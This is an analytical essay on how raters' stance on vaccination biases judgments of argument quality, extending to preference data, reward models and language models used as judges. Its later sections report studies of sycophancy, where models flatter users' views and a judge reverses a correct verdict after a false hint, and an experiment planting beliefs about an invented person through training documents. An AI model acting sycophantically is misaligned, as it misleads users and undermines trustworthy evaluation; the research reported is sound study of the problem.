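The measles argument has the higher average because supporters like it so much, but the mother's testimony ranks higher under the stricter rule because neither camp dislikes it. The two rankings can differ in this way only if the camps disagree about how much better one argument is than another. They would not differ if stance just raised or lowered all of a camp's scores by the same amount.

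Requiring support from both camps does not correct for unequal biases. If b is 0.8 for supporters and 0.4 for sceptics, an argument for vaccination gets its lower score from the sceptics, who take off 0.4. An equally good argument against vaccination gets its lower score from the supporters, who take off 0.8. This leaves a false gap of 0.4 between the two arguments, the same as with averaging.

The stricter rule also needs more raters. Suppose an argument must average at least 4 in each camp, and its true average in both is exactly 4. Each camp's measured average will fall below 4 by chance about half the time, so the argument will pass only about a quarter of the time. A camp that marks down every argument from the other side can also block them all.

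Community Notes, the system through which users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, publishes a note when people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The system infers people's viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, so nobody has to state a political view. Its model predicts ratings from how generously each person rates and how well their viewpoint matches the note's. A note does well if it gets more support than those two factors predict. The approach depends on people rating many of the same items, which rarely happens in a one-off study of arguments.

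### Equal camps or a representative sample

Whether the camps should be equal depends on what the researcher wants to know. If 90% of parents support vaccination and b is 0.6, a representative panel will rate an argument for vaccination 0.96 points higher than an equally good one against it. That gap accurately predicts how parents in general would rate the two arguments, but it is misleading as a comparison of their quality. A campaign that wants to reach sceptics should look at the sceptics' ratings alone, since it has little use for the average from either a representative or a balanced panel.

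Giving the camps equal weight also needs a reason. On a 50/50 panel in that country, each sceptic counts as much as nine supporters. This makes sense as a way to cancel a bias that both camps share, but less sense if sceptics rate an argument lower because they have the facts about measles wrong, since their error then gets half the weight in the average.

A researcher who is unsure whether the balanced or the population-weighted average will be useful should recruit equal camps and adjust the weights later. With 50 supporters and 50 sceptics, and a standard deviation of 0.8 in each camp, the balanced average has a standard error of 0.08. Weighting the same ratings 90 to 10 to represent all parents raises it only to 0.10. A representative sample of 100 parents would include about 10 sceptics, and giving them half the weight to get a balanced average would raise the standard error from 0.08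 to 0.13.

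## What ratings of vaccination arguments show

Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025), in *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, asked two vaccine-hesitant and two pro-vaccine people to judge replies to tweets that opposed vaccination. They concluded that the raters preferred one kind of reply "irrespective of their position on vaccination". That may be true, but their published figures can't establish it, and two people per side are too few to compare the groups.

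### Two replies to each tweet

The tweets came from CAVES, a collection of about 10,000 anti-vaccine tweets, each labeled with its concerns, such as side effects, religious objections or rushed testing. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote two replies to each of 100 tweets. The prompt for reply A was only an instruction to write a strong counter-argument, while the prompt for reply B also described the tweet's concerns. For a tweet claiming that a vaccine could be ready so soon only if the virus was man-made, the prompt for reply B included an added instruction to discuss conspiracy theories and claims of insufficient testing.

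The four raters, recruited through Prolific, saw each tweet with its list of concerns and the two replies in random order. They chose the reply they thought dealt with the concerns more effectively and gave a brief reason. The table shows how many of the four votes went to reply B. Its last column gives the number of tweets expected if every vote had a 58% chance of going to B, regardless of tweet or rater.

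| Votes for reply B | Tweets | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 24 | 17 |
| 2 | 26 | 36 |
| 3 | 33 | 33 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 |

Dhanuka and colleagues published only the first two columns. The expected numbers, and the other calculations from this table below, are not theirs.

The rows add up to 101 tweets, but the study had 100, so one row is probably off by one. As printed, the table gives B 235 of 404 votes, or 58%. B won 48 tweets, lost 27 and tied 26. If these four people had no overall preference, a lead this large over the 75 decided tweets would occur about 2% of the time, so they probably leaned towards B.

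The paper describes the preference as strong because over 75% of tweets favoured B or were tied. The table's figure is 73%, and by the same measure 52% of tweets favoured A or were tied. The paper also cites the many 3:1 and 4:0 results as a sign that B was more than slightly better. But 48 tweets had one of those results, and about 45 would if each vote had a 58% chance of going to B.

### Did the raters agree?

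Like alpha, Fleiss' kappa compares raters' agreement with chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Four raters form six pairs. All six pairs agree if the vote is unanimous, three agree if it is 3:1, and two agree if it is 2:2. Across the whole table, 331 of 606 pairs agree, or 54.6%. Two raters choosing at random, each with a 58% chance of picking B, would agree 51.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 0.07, barely above chance.

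Whether one rater preferred B for a particular tweet is therefore almost no help in predicting whether another rater did. Either all four raters mildly preferred B overall or some of them preferred it more strongly, but they mostly disagreed about which tweets it suited.

### Why the totals cannot separate the camps

Disagreement between individuals doesn't show that the camps disagreed. Two supporters and two sceptics can split two against two in six ways, and two of those put the supporters on one side and the sceptics on the other. If stance had no effect, about a third of the 26 ties, or nearly nine, should still fall along camp lines. Chance alone would produce 14 or more such ties only about one time in 40. The published table doesn't show how each rater voted, and the appendix gives examples of preferred replies but no breakdown by stance.

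The totals do limit how far apart the camps could have been. Suppose one camp cast as many of the votes for B as possible. It could have cast all of them when a tweet received one or two, but only two when a tweet received three, so the third must have come from the other camp.

| Votes for reply B | Tweets | Most votes from one camp | Votes left for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
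| 1 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 52 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | 66 | 33 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 101 | 172 | 63 |

Each camp cast 202 votes. The totals fit two camps that each chose B 58% of the time. They also fit one camp choosing B 85% of the time and the other 31%, which would mean that the second camp clearly preferred A. Either camp could have been the one that preferred A.

The extreme case is unlikely, because every tie would have to fall along camp lines and every lone vote would have to come from the camp that fits the pattern. A less extreme split is more plausible. If one camp chose B 68% of the time and the other 49%, only the first would have preferred B, and the claim that annotators' position on vaccination made no difference would be false.

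Publishing the votes by camp would show how these four people voted, but four people are too few to draw conclusions about supporters and sceptics in general. Suppose the two sceptics chose B for 70 and 66 tweets and the two supporters chose it for 52 and 47. This difference could be due to chance, because even if people's views on vaccines had no bearing on how much they liked B, the two raters who chose it most often would belong to the same camp one time in three. The sceptics might have had unrelated reasons for choosing B, such as a liking for a warm tone or shorter sentences.

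Adding raters would solve this problem, but adding tweets would not, for the same reason that extra arguments hardly reduced the standard error of a panel with two raters on each side. With four raters in each camp, every rater in one camp would rank above every rater in the other by chance only two times in 70. With five in each camp, this would happen only two times in 252.

With only two sceptics, a single supporter who lied to get into the study would also have made up half the sceptical camp. Dhanuka and colleagues chose people with approval ratings of 99% to 100% for their earlier work on Prolific, but a high approval rating isn't evidence of a person's views on vaccines.

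### Replies on the same side

Both replies to each tweet defend vaccination, and such same-side pairs can hardly reveal whether annotators favor their own side. At most, the panel could have shown that pro and anti annotators like different kinds of argument for vaccination.

Some pairs, though, are nearly on opposite sides of a narrower question. One tweet against a "Nationwide vaccine" carried the label for mandatory vaccination. Reply A was that vaccines are safe and effective, while reply B was that mandates raise vaccination rates and prevent outbreaks. A person who favours vaccines but opposes compulsion would agree with A and disagree with B.

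The task also favoured B. Raters saw the list of concerns that B's prompt had included, and one criterion for choosing was whether a reply covered them all. A supporter and a sceptic who both checked the replies against the list would often choose B, and they would agree because of the instructions. B's 58% of the vote is not much given that advantage.

According to the paper, raters tended to disagree when one reply relied on facts and logic and the other on emotion. They also tended to disagree when some read the tweet as a complaint about personal freedom and others read it as a worry about safety. Supporters and sceptics could plausibly differ on both points, but the paper sorts the raters' reasons by which reply they favoured, not by who gave them.

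For the tweet that cited the 91st Psalm as the best protection, the raters preferred A, which mentioned that many religious leaders endorse vaccination, even though B's prompt had named religion as the concern. It would be useful to know whether the two hesitant raters were the ones who valued the sentence about religious leaders.

### Larger studies that did not ask about stance

Other researchers have compared vaccine texts using many more raters, but without finding out the raters' own views. In *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025), 99 Americans each read five pairs of articles. In each pair, one article was by a professional fact-checker and the other by a language model, and both corrected the same false claim about COVID-19. Participants found the model's article more persuasive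 in 62% of the 495 comparisons and the fact-checker's in 29%.

That is about a fifth more judgments than the tweet study collected, but from 99 people instead of four, so one person's taste could hardly have produced the result. The readers gave their age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not their views on vaccines or the pandemic. They were more likely to be persuaded by the model's article when it appealed less to authority than the fact-checker's did, but without their views we can't tell whether this came mainly from readers who distrust health authorities. If it did, the finding matters for campaigns aimed at sceptics, but if it came from readers in general, stance would have little to do with it.

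The preference is not evidence of better reasoning either. Zhou and colleagues did not check the articles' accuracy, and they report that citing reputable sources made the models' articles seem professional even when the citations were wrong or the sources did not exist.

Gullison and Fu (2025), in *Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence*, had 138 people compare six pro-vaccination messages with versions ChatGPT had rewritten to be more interesting. The rewritten versions were favoured by 0.11 points on a scale from −5 to 5, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The survey asked for participants' opinions of ChatGPT but not of vaccines.

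The order of the messages mattered much more. The rewritten message scored 0.79 on average in the four questions where it came first, and −1.21 in the two where it came second. If coming first helps either kind of message equally, it adds about one point, and without that advantage the rewritten messages would be slightly behind the originals, at −0.21. Six pairs are too few to be sure, because the two pairs where the original came first may just have had better originals.

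An order effect like this can make supporters and sceptics appear to prefer the same argument, if they all see the same message first and many of them pick it because it came first. Dhanuka and colleagues avoided this by randomising the order of the replies.

German researchers came closer to measuring stance by asking roughly 1,000 people how much they trusted the Standing Committee on Vaccination, which issues the country's vaccine recommendations. They also had them rate an argument for flu vaccination. Participants found the argument stronger when it carried the committee's name instead of ChatGPT's, especially if they trusted the committee. But trust in the committee is not a stance on flu vaccination, since someone can trust its advice in general and see no need for a flu vaccine.

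### Vaccinated and unvaccinated readers

In *Working With AI to Persuade*, Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared pro-vaccination messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, with messages from GPT-3, a language model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They also recorded whether participants had been vaccinated against COVID-19. Each of 852 people read one pro-vaccination message, rated its effectiveness and argument strength from 1 to 5, then gave their attitude to vaccination on a nine-point scale centred on 0.

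| | Vaccinated: CDC | Vaccinated: GPT-3 | Unvaccinated: CDC | Unvaccinated: GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument strength | 4.07 | 4.17 | 2.76 | 3.05 |
| Effectiveness | 3.73 | 3.77 | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Attitude to vaccination | 3.46 | 3.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 |

Vaccinated people rated the arguments more than a point stronger than unvaccinated people did, but both groups preferred GPT-3's messages. Karinshak and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in the size of that preference for argument strength or effectiveness. How the groups are weighted therefore makes little difference. GPT-3 leads on argument strength by 0.20 points if the two groups count equally, and by 0.12 if each person counts equally.

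The table includes 258 unvaccinated people, so it is much better evidence that two camps share a preference than four raters could provide. But the vaccinated group's preference was so slight that it could be chance. The researchers had also picked GPT-3's ten best messages without selecting the CDC's in the same way, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-3 generally wrote better messages.

The gap between the groups is harder to interpret. Nobody read more than one message, and none of the messages argued against vaccination, so the unvaccinated people may just have been harsher raters in general. Their attitudes toward vaccination also varied widely and were close to neutral on average, so as a group they were not firm opponents. Some had probably skipped the vaccine for medical or practical reasons.

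Participants read randomly assigned messages, so their attitude scores are evidence of the messages' effects. Unvaccinated people who read one of GPT-3's messages were 0.89 points more favourable to vaccination afterwards than those who read one of the CDC's. Among vaccinated people the difference was only 0.15, but they were already near the top of the scale. Unvaccinated people thus had a better opinion of vaccination after reading the kind of message they rated higher. There was no group that read nothing, so it isn't clear whether GPT-3's messages raised their opinion or the CDC's lowered it.

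### Parents who read both sides

Meppelink and colleagues surveyed Dutch parents, who each read a text for vaccination and a text against it, so their ratings could show a preference for their own side. They rated how convincing, credible and useful each text was. For each question, the table gives how much higher parents rated the text for vaccination and how much that difference grew with a parent's confidence in vaccines.

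The first two columns of figures below come from the survey, and the other two are calculated from its averages and slopes. One calculated column gives the level of confidence at which the lead would disappear, and the other gives the effect of confidence relative to how much the leads varied between parents.

| Question | Average lead of the text for vaccination | Added lead per point of confidence | Confidence at which the lead disappears | Effect per point, in standard deviations |
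|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 0.65 | 0.32 | 6.0 | 0.24 |
| Useful | 0.90 | 0.44 | 6.0 | 0.26 |
| Convincing | 0.97 | 0.48 | 6.0 | 0.26 |

The parents' average confidence was 8 on a scale from 1 to 11, where 6 is the midpoint. A parent at the midpoint would be expected to rate the two texts equally on all three questions. The text for vaccination scored almost a point higher because most of the parents already favoured vaccination, and a panel centred on the midpoint would probably have rated them equally. This makes sense, as the researchers had tested the texts in advance to match them in tone, style and reading level.

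The calculation assumes that ratings change at the same rate along the whole scale and that the middle of this questionnaire is a neutral position. It also depends on relatively few parents, since only about 50 of the 480 would have scored below 6 if the confidence scores followed a bell curve. A draw between two 200-word texts means only that such a parent found them equally convincing, and it doesn't show whether vaccines are safe.

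Relative to how much parents' answers varied, their beliefs had nearly the same effect when the question asked about credibility. The unadjusted effect was smaller (0.32 instead of 0.48), but answers to that question also varied less in general. Changing one word in the question would therefore not have made these ratings much fairer.

The stance effect was larger among parents with higher health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. The researchers measured this ability with six questions about an ice cream nutrition label. Each point of confidence in vaccines added 0.64 to the lead in convincingness among parents who scored well and 0.31 among those who scored badly. Meppelink and colleagues suggest that people may need to understand a text fairly well to notice that it contradicts their views. If so, screening raters for reading ability will select more careful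 raters but also widen the gap between pro- and anti-vaccine raters.

### Finding enough sceptics

Two sceptics are also too few because sceptics differ from each other. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* reports 1,250 responses from two samples in the United Kingdom. The hesitant people fell into four psychological profiles, and two sceptics can represent at most two of them. However, more hesitant people agreed more strongly with every kind of argument against vaccines, and their answers to the different arguments were so closely related that the researchers could not confirm that particular people favoured particular arguments. This again looks like a shift in level, although agreeing with an argument is not the same as judging its quality.

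Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, recruited a larger balanced sample through Prolific. Half had said they would want a baby in their care to get all the recommended vaccines, and half had said they would not. The researchers recruited only women because they had found men's claims to oppose vaccination less reliable. This probably removed some people who falsely claimed to oppose vaccination, but it also left out male sceptics.

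The 202 women in the final sample imagined that their one-year-old had symptoms such as vomiting and headache, and rated how severe each one was. Some read that a vaccine had caused the symptoms, and others that the child had caught the disease the vaccine prevents. If the women had been defending their side, sceptics should have rated the symptoms as worse when the vaccine caused them, and supporters when the disease did. Jiménez and colleagues found no such pattern. A sample of this size could have missed a small effect, but the result suggests that people with opposite views on vaccines do not disagree about everything related to them. A symptom has no conclusion to accept or reject, which may be why stance mattered so much less here than in the ratings of arguments.

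Researchers can recruit larger groups of sceptics. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* examines how 365 Americans opposed to COVID-19 vaccination, 373 neutral and 462 in favour look up information about vaccines. Repeating the tweet comparison would require far fewer people. If fifty people from each camp each judged eight tweets, they would give 800 votes, about twice as many as in the original study. Every tweet could then have four votes from each camp. The researchers should hide the list of concerns and publish each vote with the rater's stance. To find out whether raters favour their own side, they would also have to include some replies that argue against vaccination.

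## Human preference data as a measure of argument quality

Developers of language models collect many votes like those on the anti-vaccine tweets and train models on them. These preference data record which of two texts people chose. If people tend to choose texts they agree with, a model trained on their choices will learn to write such texts, and a researcher who uses the choices to measure argument quality will mistake agreement for quality.

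### From choices to scores

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, describes the usual procedure. Annotators rank between four and nine of a model's answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

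Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters choose A over B 70% of the time, for example, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or 0.85.

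The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them. The formula also has no term for who the rater is, so its output is the same for a panel split evenly between two firm camps as for a panel of people who can't decide.

### What a lopsided panel teaches

Suppose vaccine supporters choose an argument for vaccination over an equally good one against it 80% of the time, and sceptics do so 20% of the time. The difference in reward between the two arguments then depends on the proportion of supporters to sceptics on the panel.

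| Supporters on the panel | Votes for the pro-vaccination argument | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 62% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.05 |

Suppose also that both camps choose a good argument over a weak one for the same side 70% of the time, so good reasoning adds 0.85 to an argument's score. On the panel with 90% supporters, arguing for vaccination adds 1.05. A reward model that sums these two effects would score a weak argument for vaccination 0.20 points above a good argument against it.

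The reward model's preference for measles vaccination did not come from the quality of the arguments, and a panel of 90% sceptics would have taught the model the opposite preference. Many developers would still welcome a model that favours vaccination, because the vaccine does protect children.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of training in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the developer pushes for high rewards. Suppose the model originally argued for vaccination half the time, and those arguments earn a reward 1.05 higher than arguments against it. After training, it would argue for vaccination 74% of the time if β is 1, 89% if β is 2, and over 98% if β is 4. At the highest of these values,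 the view that received a quarter of the votes would almost disappear from the model's answers.

A balanced panel removes the false difference if the camps are equally biased, but it also hides part of any real difference between the sides. When a weak argument for vaccination is compared with a good one against it, 63% of supporters and 10% of sceptics in this example would choose the weak one. The good argument therefore wins 64% of the votes instead of 70%, and the reward model learns a difference of 0.56 instead of 0.85. If everyone always voted for their own side, the model would learn no difference.

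### Choosing the reply one agrees with

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, took 100 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Each post had a human reply that had changed the poster's mind, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a competing reply. Three raters per post reported whether they agreed with the post and with each reply, then chose the reply more likely to change the poster's view.

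For 58 of the 100 posts, the raters agreed with both replies or with neither. For 37 of the other 42, they chose the reply they agreed with. Their general preference for the model's replies may explain part of this apparently strong effect. They chose the model's reply for 83 posts, and a majority agreed with 92 of the model's replies, compared with 66 of the human replies. If all these counts use majority votes, they imply the following breakdown.

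| Reply the raters agreed with | Posts | Chose the model's reply | Chose the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 58 | 50 | 8 |
| Only the model's | 34 | 31 | 3 |
| Only the human's | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Someone who always chose the model's reply, regardless of agreement, would have picked the reply they agreed with in 34 of the 42 cases. The real evidence is in the last row. Raters chose the human reply for six of the eight posts where they agreed only with that reply, compared with eight of the 58 where they agreed with both. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but it depends on very few posts.

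The result also doesn't show that agreement caused the choice. Both replies argued against the same post, so a rater's stance on the issue gave little reason to agree with only one of them. Raters reported their agreement after reading the replies, so a convincing reply could have led them to agree. Tone might also have influenced both their agreement and their choice, since nearly all the model's replies expressed trust in the poster. A better test would relate the choices to raters' opinions of the original post, which they reported before seeing the replies.

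### Agreement with the user

In most preference data, raters judge answers to a user's request. An answer can match the views of the user, the rater, or both. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, has mostly measured agreement with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, provided early evidence that human preference data encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then used those features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

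In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also classified whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and with Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

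| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreeable answers is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter people. The finding is less reassuring for issues such as abortion or gun control, which are closest to the contested moral claims. The preference for agreeable answers was as large for those claims as for valid facts in HH-RLHF, and larger in Chatbot Arena.

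The small differences in Community Alignment suggest that the way developers collect preferences matters. But the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison can't show which part of the procedure accounts for the small differences.

To examine reward models directly, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the user increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

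Raters may prefer sycophantic answers because they share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, a balanced panel will not solve the problem. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 sceptics of vaccination each ask a model about vaccines and vote for the answer that fits their own view. The votes balance overall, but the reward model can still learn to score pro-vaccine answers higher when a supporter asks and anti-vaccine answers higher when a sceptic asks.

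Deployed systems vary in how much they adapt to the user. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six of them, using scripted users who were identical except for their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT moved towards every user's position, Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six didn't change their position for any user. Training on preferences alone therefore doesn't determine how a system will behave, because developers also write rules and filters.

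Users may not notice sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Asking raters to pick the less biased of two answers could therefore also reward agreement.

### Language models that rate bare assertions

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and training gives these models something like prior beliefs. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how these beliefs affect the models' ratings of persuasiveness. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments on subjective questions, misinformation and harmful claims, with matched texts for opposing positions.

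The simplest test used assertions without any reasons. One model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 out of 7, but gave a 6 to the same sentence with "cannot". Human raters gave both a 1. All 15 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested showed such a bias, with an average difference of up to 3.4 points. Some bare assertions that fitted a model's training scored higher than well-written arguments for the opposite conclusion.

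None of the four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, removed the bias for harmful claims and misinformation. Explicit instructions to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of the conditions.

The researchers found that 88% of the explanations for inflated scores mentioned the argument's lack of evidence. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. Its explanation mentioned the missing evidence but called the claim a "generally accepted truth". Asking a judge to explain its score may therefore reveal the error without correcting it.

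Zahraei and colleagues also followed the Tulu-3 models through three stages of training. In the middle stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The table gives the average advantage of assertions that reject a harmful or false claim over assertions that make it.

| After this stage | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
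|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Preference training enlarged the gap by 24% for harmful claims and 35% for misinformation, but most of the gap existed before that stage. Zahraei and colleagues blame the training data more than the method. That is plausible, but the study followed one model family through one sequence of training stages, so it can't separate the effects of data and method.

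The bias affected longer texts too. Scores for essays with the same structure but opposite conclusions differed by 3.40 points when Gemma-2-9b was the judge and by 0.24 when Llama-3.1-8B was. Many of the judges were small or old models, so the effects may differ in size for the best current ones. Results also varied between models, so one judge's result is not good evidence about another's.

### A fictional person as a control

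Zahraei and colleagues invented a Dr Soriel Anvik to rule out the defence that the models were right to prefer the true sentence about bleach. They trained OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, on 1,002 documents that praised him, and its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. After separate training on 836 critical documents, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7.

These examples show some of the largest shifts. On average, ratings of texts that fitted the new training rose by 1.2 to 1.3 points, and ratings of opposing texts fell by 1.0 to 1.7. The model's ratings could not have reflected the truth, because nothing about Anvik is true or false. General harshness or generosity can't explain the shifts either, because some ratings rose while others fell.

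However, the experiment does not rule out a reasonable use of prior beliefs. A person who had read a thousand documents praising Anvik would have reason to find praise of him credible, even if every document was invented. The ratings are still wrong, because the task was to judge the rhetoric, and one sentence of praise contains no more argument after the training than before. The training was also extreme, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones, so a few articles in a normal training set would probably have much less effect.

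### Why a model is not a neutral judge

Replacing a human panel with one model leaves a single rater. Averaging 100 of its ratings of the same argument evens out random variation but not the model's bias, which affects every rating. Using several models helps only if their biases differ, and in the bleach example they would all lean the same way.

The person who asks can also influence the verdict. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants, now several generations old, for feedback on arguments. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it and less if they claimed to dislike it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly, but still failed the work after a false hint from a supposed expert. Without the hint, it gave the work 0.99.

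Developers also shape the judge's standards through the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. They trained a small model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasis raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. This effect is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

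The choice of question matters for model judges as well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. A model judge found debaters more persuasive when they defended positions they had consistently taken beforehand. But another model, comparing pairs of their arguments, rated the arguments higher in quality when they went against the debaters' earlier positions. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether models argue better for positions they already hold, depending on whether the judge is asked who won or which argument was better.

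Researchers can instruct models to imitate people from each camp. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) used 20 models as simulated jurors and found that the ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe its verdicts were. But a balanced panel of simulated annotators is useful only if they judge arguments as real people in each camp do, which this result does not establish.

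### Judges chosen for their beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected a balanced panel from 650 candidates, with 34 people who held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who held sceptical ones. The participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks.

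They answered before and after discussing each claim with GPT-4o in one of two formats. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
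| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (about 15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). Debate helped both groups equally, by 7 points, but the single adviser in consultancy misled mainstream judges and slightly helped sceptics. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of mainstream judges' final answers were correct, compared with 60.9% of sceptics'. The difference between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether the two formats affected them differently was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

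The two groups were about equally accurate before any discussion, so their general beliefs gave neither much advantage on these claims. This was therefore a mild test of whether debate can overcome a strong stance. It also measured whether judges reached the right answer, which they can do without recognising the better argument. Still, each claim had a known answer against which to check the judges' choices, which preference data usually lack.

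Models instructed to imitate the participants may be useful for checking facts, but they are poor substitutes for particular people. After debates, they were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants. But they matched the corresponding person's verdict in debates only 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than a model without a persona (67.9%). Two judges as accurate as the models and the participants, but with unrelated errors, would agree about 61% of the time.

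### Recording stance and comparing arguments on the same side

If a developer records each rater's stance before the task, the reward model can include it:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(quality of A − quality of B) + b × (congruence of A − congruence of B)])

Congruence is again +1 or −1. In the earlier example, b is 0.69, which fully accounts for the supporters' 80% and the sceptics' 20%. The estimated difference in quality is then zero, even on a panel with 90% supporters. The developer can drop the last term after training and score arguments by quality alone. The method requires at least some raters from each camp, and it doesn't correct for biases that are stronger in one camp than in the other.

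Comparing two arguments on the same side removes b without requiring us to know any annotator's stance. But if a reward model is trained only on such pairs, how it scores one side against the other will depend on what its network learned in earlier training.

A same-side design can also produce rankings that are similar across political groups. Robinson and colleagues ranked their 22 debaters separately using votes from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning people. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, each group's ranking agreed with the overall one at 0.92 or more. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the overall ranking includes each group's own votes. But the right-leaning group supplied only 14% of the votes, and its ranking was still close to the overall one.

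These shared preferences matched the formal debate results much less closely. Agreement with the formal ranking was 0.43 for left-leaning raters, 0.42 for centrists and 0.61 for right-leaning raters. The formal results are an imperfect standard because the models themselves determined when to concede.

### Camp scores, separate questions and planted flaws

Developers should report how often each camp chose each text, or train a separate reward model for each camp. Training separate models requires enough votes from the smaller camp, and the developer still has to decide what to do when the models rank texts differently.

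Raters can also answer one question about how well the reasons support the conclusion and another about whether they accept the conclusion. Experiments that asked both questions still found that raters' beliefs affected their quality scores, so adding the second question helps researchers measure this effect but does not remove it.

A more direct check is to plant flaws in the arguments. A researcher can edit the measles argument so that it contradicts itself, then see whether both camps prefer the original and the reward model scores it higher. The same edit to an argument against vaccination should lower its score by about as much. If the reward model penalises the contradiction only in arguments against vaccination, it has learned not to penalise flaws when an argument supports a favoured conclusion. The bare assertions in the study by Zahraei and colleagues are an extreme version of this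 test, with every reason removed. A model can pass the test and still miss kinds of flaws that the researcher did not plant.

Comparing preferences with attitude change would test only whether the texts people choose also persuade them.

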